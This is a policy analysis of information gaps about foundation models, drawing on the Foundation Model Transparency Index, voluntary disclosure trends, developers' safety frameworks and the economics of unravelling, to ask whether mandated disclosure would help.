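# Would mandatory disclosure close the information gaps that markets leave about foundation models?

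## Who needs information about foundation models, and how could they get it?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that many other organizations then adapt to their own uses. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One model can power a chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool that summarizes medical notes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that EU law defines the term "general-purpose AI model" in much the same way. Relatively few companies build these models because doing so takes so much data and computing power. Far more people depend on them, and some do not know it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, points out that a foundation model can power an application without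 its users being aware.

Developers publish some facts about their models and withhold others. An information gap exists when someone outside the developer needs a fact to make a decision and cannot get it.

### The supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organization "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC are furthest upstream. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services rent out the computers on which developers train and run their models. Data comes from publishers that license their archives, automated crawlers that copy web pages, and firms such as Scale AI and Mercor that supply examples written, labeled or rated by data workers. The developer turns these inputs into a model. A deployer builds the model into a product or service, and a user, such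 as a patient or a clerk, works with its output.

In practice, the roles overlap. OpenAI does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot. Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organizations, which they describe as a network with loops. Their network is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals.

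The supply chain matters for disclosure because the developer does not have all the information that outsiders want. A developer that trains on rented computers needs the cloud provider's figures before it can report energy use. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from deployers about how heavily customers use their models and for what. Companies that do business with each other can also fail to share information. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an update to a GPT model, which can spread to many downstream products when organizations communicate badly or not at all.

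Wan and colleagues sort information along the same chain. Their Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. Thirty-four cover the "upstream" domain, meaning the data, labor, computing power and energy that went into a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover the "downstream" domain of distribution, use and effects.

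### Transparency is not openness

Transparency means access to information about a model and its developer, while openness means access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run, modify and probe the model, but the download doesn't include a list of the training data or a record of how much electricity training used.

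Open weights and transparency tend to go together, but only loosely. The company Writer keeps the weights of its flagship model closed and scores well on the Index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released theirs and score poorly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Confusing open weights with transparency can have legal consequences. Bommasani and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act exempts open models from transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk, although every developer must publish a summary of its training data.

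### Four people with a question

An illustrator who has posted her drawings online for years may see an image generator produce pictures close to her style and want to know whether the developer trained on her work. The answer would help her decide whether to sue, ask for a license fee, or put a machine-readable refusal on her website. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) observes that without seeing the training data, rightsholders cannot verify that AI companies respect their preferences.

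Her question is also much narrower than most disclosures. One Index indicator covers the five largest public datasets that went into a model, and another covers the name of the developer's crawler and how to opt out of it. A developer could disclose all of this without revealing whether the model was trained on her drawings, since they might be in a smaller source or have been filtered out of a large one. She needs the answer to a membership query, which checks whether a particular item was in the training data.

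A hospital choosing software to summarize patient records needs to know how each vendor's model performs on records like its own, how it fails, what happens to the patients' data, and whether the model will change after the purchase. The hospital needs this information to choose a vendor, decide which tasks to allow, and decide how much checking by clinicians to build in. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), buyers who cannot see how a developer trained a model tend to judge it by observed performance and documented behavior, and so rely more on their own testing and monitoring.

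Published test scores are of limited help to the hospital. If the test questions were also in the training data, a high score partly reflects memorization. None of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index adequately discloses the extent of that overlap. The hospital may also be buying from a software firm that buys from the developer, and would then have to get all its answers through that firm.

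Electricity planners have to forecast demand years ahead because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. A forecast that is too low risks shortages, and one that is too high leaves households paying for plant that nobody needs. Power producers also worry about overbuilding, and EPSA's *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026) welcomes a bill on better demand forecasting for this reason. To forecast well, planners want to know how much power data centers draw now, where new ones will open, and which announced projects are real. Martucci's *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (2026) reports that special tariffs for large loads and other measures to screen out speculative projects are taking shape in the United States.

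Forecasts of national electricity use have changed within a single year. In January 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, expected use to grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, as reported in Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*. By September it expected 2% in each year, according to Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*. The information AI developers publish is of limited help to forecasters. Some developers give the energy used in an average exchange with a model, but Wan and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out training and can't yield a total without the number of exchanges. Most developers do not disclose that number.

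The regulator in the fourth case has to judge whether a new model poses a severe risk, such as helping someone mount a serious cyberattack. Bommasani and colleagues say this judgment draws on, among other things, the risks the developer considered, its safeguards, the tests it ran before release, and how it protects the weights from theft. If outsiders did some of the testing, the regulator also needs to know how much time and access they had, whether the developer paid them, and what it let them disclose. The regulator may then decide to investigate, press for more safeguards, or spend a small enforcement budget elsewhere.

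A developer presumably has, or could reconstruct, the training data record that the illustrator needs, but it may have no reliable answer for the regulator about a severe risk. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can usefully disclose only what they know, and that they do not know enough on their own about a technology this new and complex. Sometimes an outsider has to produce the information before anyone can disclose it.

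### Four routes

Bommasani and colleagues reduce the design of a disclosure policy to what developers should disclose and to whom. Information about a model can travel by at least four routes, which differ mainly in who receives it.

Publishing information reaches the most people, including people nobody thought to consult. Bommasani and colleagues favor publication in many cases because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harm from a technology, and governments have limited staff. Published information also reaches rivals and attackers. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and bad actors work out its methods.

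A paying customer can get information through a contract. The hospital can demand test results on records like its own, a promise about data retention, and notice before the model changes. How much it gets depends on its bargaining power, and the contract may forbid it to share what it learns. The illustrator has no contract, so she gets nothing this way. Contracts can also keep information secret, as when a licensing deal or cloud agreement forbids the developer to reveal its terms.

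A developer can also report confidentially to a public authority. The EU's AI Act combines this with the first two routes. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and give further documentation to EU and national authorities and to the firms that build on their models. Confidential reporting protects the developer's secrets, but the public has to trust the authority to read the report closely and act on it. This is less of a drawback for the regulator than for the other three, who would never see the report.

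Access differs from the other routes because an auditor or researcher can examine the model, the data or the company's records directly, without having to rely on the developer's account. Such access to training data is rare. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a summary of the 2025 Index by its researchers, names IBM as the only company that opens its training data to outside parties such as auditors.

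The right source may also be someone other than the developer. To get information that electricity planners need, the EIA turned to data centers. In March 2026 it announced voluntary pilot studies of 196 companies that operate data centers in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, with questions on power sources, consumption, servers and cooling. On November 27, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it proposed an annual survey of every data center of one megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers, to replace estimates with figures for individual facilities. The survey doesn't require AI developers to describe their models, but it won't show how much of the load comes from AI unless it includes a question about that.

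### The claim

Wan and colleagues found that developers were least transparent about training data, computing power, how their models are used and the effects of that use, and that the average transparency score fell between 2024 and 2025. They "do not currently expect transparency to improve based on current market forces" for many of the topics on which companies say little. Market forces here are pressures to disclose that come from customers, investors, rivals and reputation rather than from the law. The alternative is a mandate, a legal duty to disclose specified information to the public, customers or a regulator.

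The claim is a forecast about "many" topics, not all, and it concerns current conditions. In their introduction, Wan and colleagues conclude only that the forecast warrants considering whether intervention is desirable. In the abstract they go further and refer to areas "where more aggressive policy interventions are necessary". They don't argue in either place that any particular mandate would work, and the paper does not test one. A reader could accept the forecast and still think that a duty to publish would produce only vague documents.

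The forecast also calls for caution. IBM scored 95 out of 100 under the same market conditions as everyone else, and Wan and colleagues conclude that company choice explains much of the variation in scores. The Index counts only public information, and a hospital may learn a good deal by contract about a developer with a low score. One company declined to take part on the ground that this kind of transparency does not suit firms that sell to enterprises. That is a weak excuse, since the three highest scorers are such firms, but it does point to this real limit of the Index.

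Much of the literature comes from overlapping groups of authors. Rishi Bommasani leads the Index, helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, was a lead writer of the California report, and co-wrote the supply-chain map. Agreement among these four works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams would be.

### When is a gap closed?

Publishing a document online does not by itself close an information gap. Bommasani and colleagues ask for information that is "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable". Four similar tests follow from the cases above.

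1. The information reaches the person who needs it. A confidential file on training data would fail the illustrator and might satisfy a regulator.

2. People can compare it across developers. IBM and Writer both told the Index what their models cost to build, about $10 million and $7 to $8 million. IBM counted data processing as a separate item of $4 million, while Writer gave only computing and research. An outsider can compare the totals, roughly, but not the parts.

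3. Someone other than the developer can check it. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the Index publish evaluations of what their models can do, and only two publish the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat them.

4. The person can act on it, which requires enough detail and also a choice to make. *Model Maps* (2026) criticizes California's training-data law, AB 2013, on the first count: a developer must state whether it used synthetic data (data that another model or program generated) but need not name the exact source. On the second count, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how developers that bundle tools and specialized features with their models can lock customers in. A hospital in that position might learn that its model is the worse one and be unable to switch.

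## What do developers disclose voluntarily, and is it improving?

A mandate would add little if developers were already closing an information gap on their own. The fullest record of what they publish is the Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have released three times since October 2023. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Most of the fall in 2025 came from changes in which companies the team scored, so it is weak evidence that companies became less open. The evidence better supports the narrower findings that some companies stopped publishing particular facts, a few began disclosing much more, and several topics have remained undisclosed throughout.

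### How the Index works

Each of the 100 indicators covers one thing a company might publish, such as the size of its training data or the name of its cloud provider. The team defines what satisfies each indicator and gives an example. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies, so publishing its terms of use counts as much as publishing the amount of computing power used in training.

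For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer did so. The team picked six more companies for their importance (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) and compiled reports on them from public documents. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they have no score.

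Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week for a first reply. Companies clarified or extended their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points between the draft and final versions, so nearly a quarter of the final average came from the reply stage. Asking for replies helps draw information out of companies, but it makes the score a less accurate measure of what they would have published anyway.

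A company can also earn a point without disclosing the information. Since 2025, a company that lacks the information can earn the point by saying so and naming the party that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company can generally earn the point by explaining the restriction. A developer that trains on rented computers could thus satisfy the energy indicator by naming its cloud provider, which would leave an electricity planner without a figure. The team never checks a company's statements against its internal records.

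The Index team has ties to some of the companies and rules it writes about. The paper compares companies that signed the EU's code of practice with companies that did not, and Bommasani helped write that code. Kevin Klyman, a co-author, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that all scores were final before he moved, that he did no further work on the project, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions. The two Stanford centers that house the Index also have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The team discloses all this and says the partnerships did not affect the scoring. It also publishes the companies' reports, so readers can check the scores against them.

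A 2026 edition of the index does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026 the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Stanford's AI Index, a separate annual survey of the whole field that Help Net Security covered in April 2026, also gives the fall from 58 to 40, but this is the 2025 result with the average of 40.69 rounded down. That result covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

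The 2025 paper also gives conflicting scores in different passages for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). Only 46 and 31 produce the stated average of 40.69, and 31 also fits the 29-point fall that the website reports for Meta. The calculations below use 46 and 31.

### Results by topic

The table lists ten of the fifteen main topics and the average share of indicators that companies satisfied in each. The last two columns split the thirteen companies by who wrote the report, using Wan and colleagues' topic scores for each company.

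| Topic | Indicators | All 13 companies | 7 that wrote their own reports | 6 whose reports the team compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties (size, languages, subject areas, outside access) | 5 | 15% | 23% | 7% |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% | 34% | 13% |
| Compute (computing power, energy, water) | 9 | 26% | 38% | 11% |
| Impact (who uses the model, and in which products) | 7 | 29% | 43% | 12% |
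| Data acquisition | 12 | 31% | 49% | 10% |
| Risks | 5 | 32% | 49% | 13% |
| Capabilities | 4 | 40% | 50% | 29% |
| Release | 8 | 69% | 79% | 58% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 5 | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Downstream mitigations (safeguards for those who build on the model) | 5 | 75% | 97% | 50% |

IBM and Writer raise the averages for data properties and compute. IBM satisfies every indicator in both categories, while Writer satisfies every indicator on compute and two of the five on data properties. The other eleven companies average about 5% on data properties and 12% on compute.

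Eight of the thirteen developers satisfy none of the data-properties indicators, so they do not publish even the size of their training data. Only IBM names the sources of the data it licensed, although journalists have reported many licensing deals between developers and publishers. An illustrator who wants to know whether her drawings were used in training would find almost no information to start from.

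Nine companies name their compute provider, which in most cases is the company itself. Only IBM and Writer disclose how much computing power, energy or water they used in the final training run. Ten companies publish nothing about environmental impact. Meta is one of the few to give a figure, 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for training its Llama 4 models. It also reports zero tons under a second method, which credits the company for matching its electricity use with clean energy. Both figures can be correct, so an outsider needs to know which method another company used before comparing its emissions with Meta's.

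Companies disclose almost as little about usage. None gives detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic has disclosed the most about what people use a model for, with a study of a million conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks in them. Companies publish privacy policies, but some companies, including Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, don't say in them whether data deleted at a user's request is also removed from the training set.

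Companies publish more about their tests, though usually too little for anyone to check them. Nearly all publish evaluations of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) test for risks before release and report the results at release. Eight list the safeguards they trained into the model, and three of those publish evidence that the safeguards work.

A second source supports the Index's finding that no company adequately discloses train-test overlap, the presence of test questions in the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 releases of models with downloadable weights, and none satisfied the overlap indicator. Some developers described removing or measuring the overlap, but only for a few of the tests whose results they published, which was not enough to satisfy the indicator.

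Every company discloses its terms of use, a change log, and the parts of its acceptable-use policy that cover who may use the model and for what. These disclosures describe what a customer may do and contain little about what the developer did.

### Which companies disclose more

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Few companies scored near the average. Wan and colleagues sort the companies into a top group of IBM, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), a middle group of seven between 26 and 46, and a bottom group of Mistral (18), Midjourney and xAI. The gap is widest on the upstream indicators, where IBM earned all 34 points and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

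The clearest difference is that companies selling to businesses disclose more, on average, than companies selling to consumers. Wan and colleagues classify a company with only its own paid programming interface as enterprise-facing, one with only a mobile app as consumer-facing, and one with both as a hybrid. The four enterprise companies average 68, the seven hybrids 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, 22 or 23. The likely reason is that a business customer takes on some of a model's risk and asks questions that a person chatting with a free app does not. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39, below the average for all thirteen. The pattern therefore shows that having business customers can go together with disclosure, but not that it reliably leads to disclosure.

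Releasing weights explains less of the difference in Index scores than the averages suggest. The five developers that released the weights of their flagship models average 50, against 35 for the eight that did not. Most of that gap is due to IBM, without which the open developers average 39. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scores 32, below the closed group's median of 37. Islam and Zaman find a similar split among models that anyone can download. Releases with only weights met 5 of the 24 indicators on average, while those that also included substantial training code and data met 16. They note that this is partly true by definition, since some of the indicators concern code and data. Still, the second group shows that developers can publish this information. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The Index leaves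 out nonprofit and academic developers, so its averages exclude efforts like this.

The largest American developers disclose similar amounts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all score between 31 and 46 out of 100. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

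### Is transparency falling?

Changes in method explain much of both the rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025. In 2023 the team searched for public information by itself. In 2024 it required companies to write reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Much of the jump from 37 to 58 therefore came from asking companies for information. The 2023 figure may also be too low, because human searchers can miss public information. When the team ran an AI agent alongside its own searchers in 2025, the agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information on 8 that the people had found. Almost all of the extra information was outside the upstream domain.

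In 2025 the team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. It also made the criteria stricter. A company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

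The set of companies also changed. Among the nine companies scored in both years, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29, Mistral 37 and AI21 Labs fewer than 10. The nine fell by five or six points on average, about a third of the 17-point drop in the published averages. Turnover accounts for the rest. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average under 22, while the five companies that dropped out averaged above 60 in 2024.

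Who writes the report matters too. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored 54 on average, compared with 25 for those whose reports the Index team wrote. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, which suggests that a search of public documents finds little of this information. Willingness to disclose also explains some of the gap. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released weights or a change log, so writing a report could not affect the score. Companies that wrote reports satisfied an average of 4.6 of the six, and the others 3.5.

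The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years scored less than two points lower on average in 2025, on a harder set of questions, which is no evidence of a general decline in disclosure. But the average hides a large divergence. Meta and IBM were 4 points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025. IBM's rise is hard to interpret because the team gave companies example answers for the first time in 2025, and IBM's disclosures follow the format of those examples almost throughout. IBM probably became both more open and better at answering the questionnaire.

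Some developers have stopped disclosing information they used to publish, which is stronger evidence of decline because it does not depend on scoring. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the amount of computation it used for training (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations), the energy used (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and estimated carbon emissions (2 to 300 tons). In 2025 it published none of these and pointed instead to its providers' sustainability programs. It also stopped giving the size of its training data, which it had reported as 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Its documentation for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems catch and punish misuse, and its documentation for o3 has far less on this. Amazon had promised to notify customers of a new model version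 and give them time to migrate. For its newer models, it told the Index team that it does not publicly disclose a versioning protocol, although its cloud service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle.

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford University. Google was late with the model card (a short document describing a model and its tests) and the technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned Google about its public commitments to release both.

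These examples show that voluntary disclosure can lapse, but not how often. Wan and colleagues could have tallied gains and losses across nine companies and nine unchanged indicators, but they gave examples instead. Some of the examples are also debatable. They count it as a loss that Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2024 but only the chip type and 7.38 million chip-hours in 2025. For someone estimating total computing power, the chip-hours are arguably more useful. Mistral lost the point for open weights because it decided to sell a closed model, and it would have been odd to score that any other way.

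Islam and Zaman scored successive releases within ten model families on the same 24 indicators about pretraining (the main training run on broad data). The later release scored lower in 11 of 24 comparisons, higher in 6 and the same in 7. DeepSeek's score went from 6 to 3 over its six entries, and Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6 and recovered to 8. This is only weak evidence of a decline, because 17 tosses of a fair coin, one for each score that changed, would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. Islam and Zaman used a language model for the first round of coding. Both then checked every entry, but they did not code independently of each other.

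Total scores don't show which disclosures a developer has added or dropped. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a fully open family of models, both scored 17, but between the two releases the developer added three disclosures and dropped three others, including the computing power used in the final training run. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and gave the proportion from each. The reports for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 give no equivalent breakdown, so researchers can't assume that the later models used the same mix of sources. The Llama 3.1 report does describe how Meta processed the data, which the Llama 2 report described too vaguely to earn any points.

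The share of companies that agreed to write a report when the team contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, a sign of retreat that doesn't depend on scores.

### Evidence from outside the Index

Wan and colleagues summarize *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Jennifer Wang and three co-authors examined the commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration. The study found the least public evidence that companies were keeping their commitment to protect model weights from theft. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing on it. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to new disclosures that companies made for the Index.

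This is plausibly a case where a public promise produced little by itself and more once somebody asked for the details. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different sets of companies, and the studies are not independent because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) gives a more favorable picture. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose founders include several large AI companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 organizations document the effects of their models after release. It found significant progress among the leading organizations on sharing usage information, and moderate progress on supporting research on societal impact, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. According to the report, the public has more information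 than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs.

The rest of the field lags, though it is unclear by how much. On usage information, the summary rates the other organizations' progress as "Limited" in one table and "Moderate" in another. Even the leaders have made progress on only some questions. Developers report child sexual abuse material that their models generate or that users upload, but the public cannot tell how common other misuse is. Developers have published warnings about entry-level jobs but no research on the risk of abuse among the workers who supply their data. They report environmental effects in ways that cannot be compared.

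Partnership on AI's findings are compatible with the Index's low score for usage data. The indicators cover the amount, categories and geography of use, along with data retention, so a developer can publish an informative study of what people do with its model and still meet few of them. Partnership on AI also covers a later period, and developers may have published more since 2025. Its finding suggests companies can become more open about what people use their models for while still withholding how much people use them.

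Twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks, after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The Index gives credit for some of the frameworks' content, such as the thresholds at which a company considers a risk unacceptable, and 7 of 13 companies earned that point in 2025. But companies can weaken a framework after publishing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

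Zhu then compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement. For 64% of the material changes, a reader of that account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. This strict count includes cases where the developer mentioned the general area but left out the substance. Developers gave no indication of 30% of the changes. They also flagged weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones.

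Developers' practices vary considerably. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for each revision since version 2.2 of its policy, while xAI has published no account of its revisions. Zhu's figures depend on judgments about what counts as a material change. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no second person coded independently. The data still seem reliable enough to conclude that most changes weakened commitments and that change logs are a poor guide to those changes. Evaluators for the 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

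### Which topics open up and which stay closed

Developers publish some information without being asked. The last column of the table gives a rough test of how much, because the Index team compiled those six reports mainly from documents that were already public, though Anthropic and DeepSeek commented on their drafts. These companies still satisfied 67% of the indicators on acceptable-use policies and 58% of those on release. The information developers volunteer includes terms of use, change logs, rules for users and headline test results. Publishing these helps a company sell its model or protect itself in a dispute, so it would probably do so whatever the rules were. The hospital gets some of what it needs this way, but not tests that it could repeat.

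Developers have disclosed other information under pressure, such as their measures against the theft of model weights. In 2024, when the Index team first required reports, several companies stated for the first time how much computing power they had used, whether they had paid people to create training data, and how they enforced their usage policies. New information supplied about half of that year's points for AI21 Labs and Writer. Developers published safety frameworks after an international summit. Pressure may also have prompted studies of what people use models for, although Partnership on AI's summary does not establish what caused them. Disclosures made under pressure are the easiest to lose. AI21 Labs withdrew its compute figures within about a year, and developers have been weakening their safety frameworks.

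Training data has been the most closed topic in all three editions of the Index, and most companies still disclose little about it despite repeated requests. In 2023 every company was also opaque about the downstream effects of its model, and in 2025 the average score for impact was still 29%. Companies have probably been just as closed about how much their models are used, but the Index has no long record of this because four of its five indicators on usage data were new in 2025. The same is true of train-test overlap, which became a separate indicator only in 2025.

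Disclosure of computing power is harder to classify. Smaller companies have published figures when asked, and IBM and Writer still do. But Wan and colleagues report that developers disclose least about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most computing power to train. These models also matter most to electricity planners, who can learn little about them from the industry average.

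## Why would a market leave information undisclosed?

Foundation model developers publish little about training data, computing power, usage and social effects. A well-known result in economics predicts that sellers will disclose such information, because buyers will assume that a silent seller has something to hide. The result depends on strict conditions, and most of the information developers withhold fails at least one of them.

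### The case for leaving it to the market

Economists call the result unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can stay silent or be vague, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee.

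If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer will infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer will infer that an unlabeled box is empty. Even a seller with only three apples therefore does better by disclosing the number, and only a seller with an empty box has no reason to disclose it.

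The argument works even with a single seller, because buyers' suspicion creates the pressure to disclose. With many sellers, the best one discloses first to distinguish itself. That lowers the average quality of the silent sellers, so the next best has a reason to disclose, and so on. Milgrom (1981) gave a game-theoretic version of the argument. Grossman asked what a disclosure law adds to a law against lying, and under these conditions it adds only cost.

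Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on how sellers disclose quality, list eight conditions behind the result:

1. Quality runs along one scale.
2. Sellers know the quality of their own products and buyers do not.
3. Disclosure is free.
4. Sellers do not act strategically toward one another.
5. Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
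6. Buyers are alike.
7. Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
8. Buyers know what range of quality is on the market.

The argument also depends on someone being able to check the seller's statements. Grossman contrasts a seller who promises ten oranges with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, since "best" is too vague to verify. A developer's claim to source data responsibly is similarly vague. Even an exact claim about the size of the training data is harder to check than the number of oranges, because the customer never receives the data.

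Unravelling often fails in markets simpler than this one. Makers of fattier salad dressings, for example, left the fat content off their labels until a law required it. Dranove and Jin also describe Jin's study of American health maintenance organizations, a type of health insurer, which found that only half disclosed their quality through the national accrediting body. Cost was not the main reason for withholding it, since some insurers reported their results to the body but told it not to publish them under their names.

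### How silence can last

A simplified, hypothetical example shows how unravelling can stop partway. Suppose the quality of developers' data practices is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and proving that quality costs a developer *c*. Buyers know the average quality of developers that don't disclose and pay them accordingly. Disclosing changes a developer's price by a share *a* of the difference between its own quality and that average. The share is 1 if every buyer reads the disclosure and fully cares about it, and 0.25 if, for instance, only a quarter do.

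Let t be the quality at which a developer neither gains nor loses by disclosing. Developers below t stay silent, so their average quality is t/2. Disclosure would raise the price of a developer at t by a × (t − t/2), or at/2. Setting that equal to the cost c gives t = 2c/a. Because quality is spread evenly, t is also the share of developers that stay silent. If 2c/a is 1 or more, nobody discloses.

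Suppose disclosure costs c = 0.1 and the strength of buyers' response to quality is a = 1. If no developer discloses at first, buyers assume a quality of 0.5, so any developer above 0.6 gains by disclosing. The average quality of the rest is then 0.3, so those above 0.4 disclose, followed by those above 0.3 and then those above 0.25. The process stops at 0.2, with 20% of developers still silent. If buyers respond only a quarter as strongly, 80% stay silent at the same cost.

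| Cost of disclosure (c) | Silent if a = 1 | Silent if a = 0.5 | Silent if a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 80% | 100% |

If disclosure costs nothing, the formula gives t = 0 however weakly buyers respond. Weak interest therefore reduces disclosure only when disclosure has a cost, but even a small cost is enough. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that buyers judge silent developers correctly on average. If buyers instead assumed that a silent developer was as good as the average of all developers, half of developers would stay silent even when disclosure was free. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients make this kind of mistake when they still believe their own hospital is above average.

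Nobody has measured c or a for a foundation model, and a real developer has many qualities it could disclose, each at a different cost. The example is useful mainly for sorting the causes of silence into those that raise the cost of disclosure, those that weaken buyers' response, and those that make silence hard to interpret.

Nondisclosure alone does not prove that a market has failed. As Dranove and Jin report, Jovanovic (1982) found that a mandate is excessive if the cost of disclosure is the only reason sellers don't disclose. In the example with a = 1, forcing the last 20% to disclose would cost them 0.1 each. If buyers would have bought the same products anyway, the only other effect would be to change who pays how much.

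### What a developer can lose by disclosing

Jovanovic's cost could be any expense of disclosing, such as a certifier's fee. Verrecchia (1983) applied similar reasoning to proprietary costs, the losses a company suffers when others use its disclosures against it. For foundation models, the clearest example is computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies now treat their investment in computing as a main competitive advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it.

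Google has said that a figure for computing power is most revealing when combined with the model's number of parameters (its internal settings), its architecture and a summary of its training data. If so, the competitive harm from one disclosure depends on what else is public, and a law requiring a data summary could make developers more protective of their compute figures. Developers also disclose least about the models that probably took the most computing power to train, which fits the idea that they withhold information to keep it from competitors.

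But a developer can claim that disclosure would help its rivals whether or not that is true. Anthropic gave the Index team the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. An outsider cannot tell from that sentence which of the 27 disclosures would help a rival and which would only take some work.

For training data, lawsuits are probably the larger cost. Wan and colleagues point to the copyright cases against several developers, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A list of sources would help authors and publishers find out whether they have a claim, so the developers with the most doubtful sources have the most to lose by publishing one. Google says it withholds this information because people who know the sources could plant harmful material in them. That risk is a better argument against naming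 future sources than against describing data that a developer has already collected.

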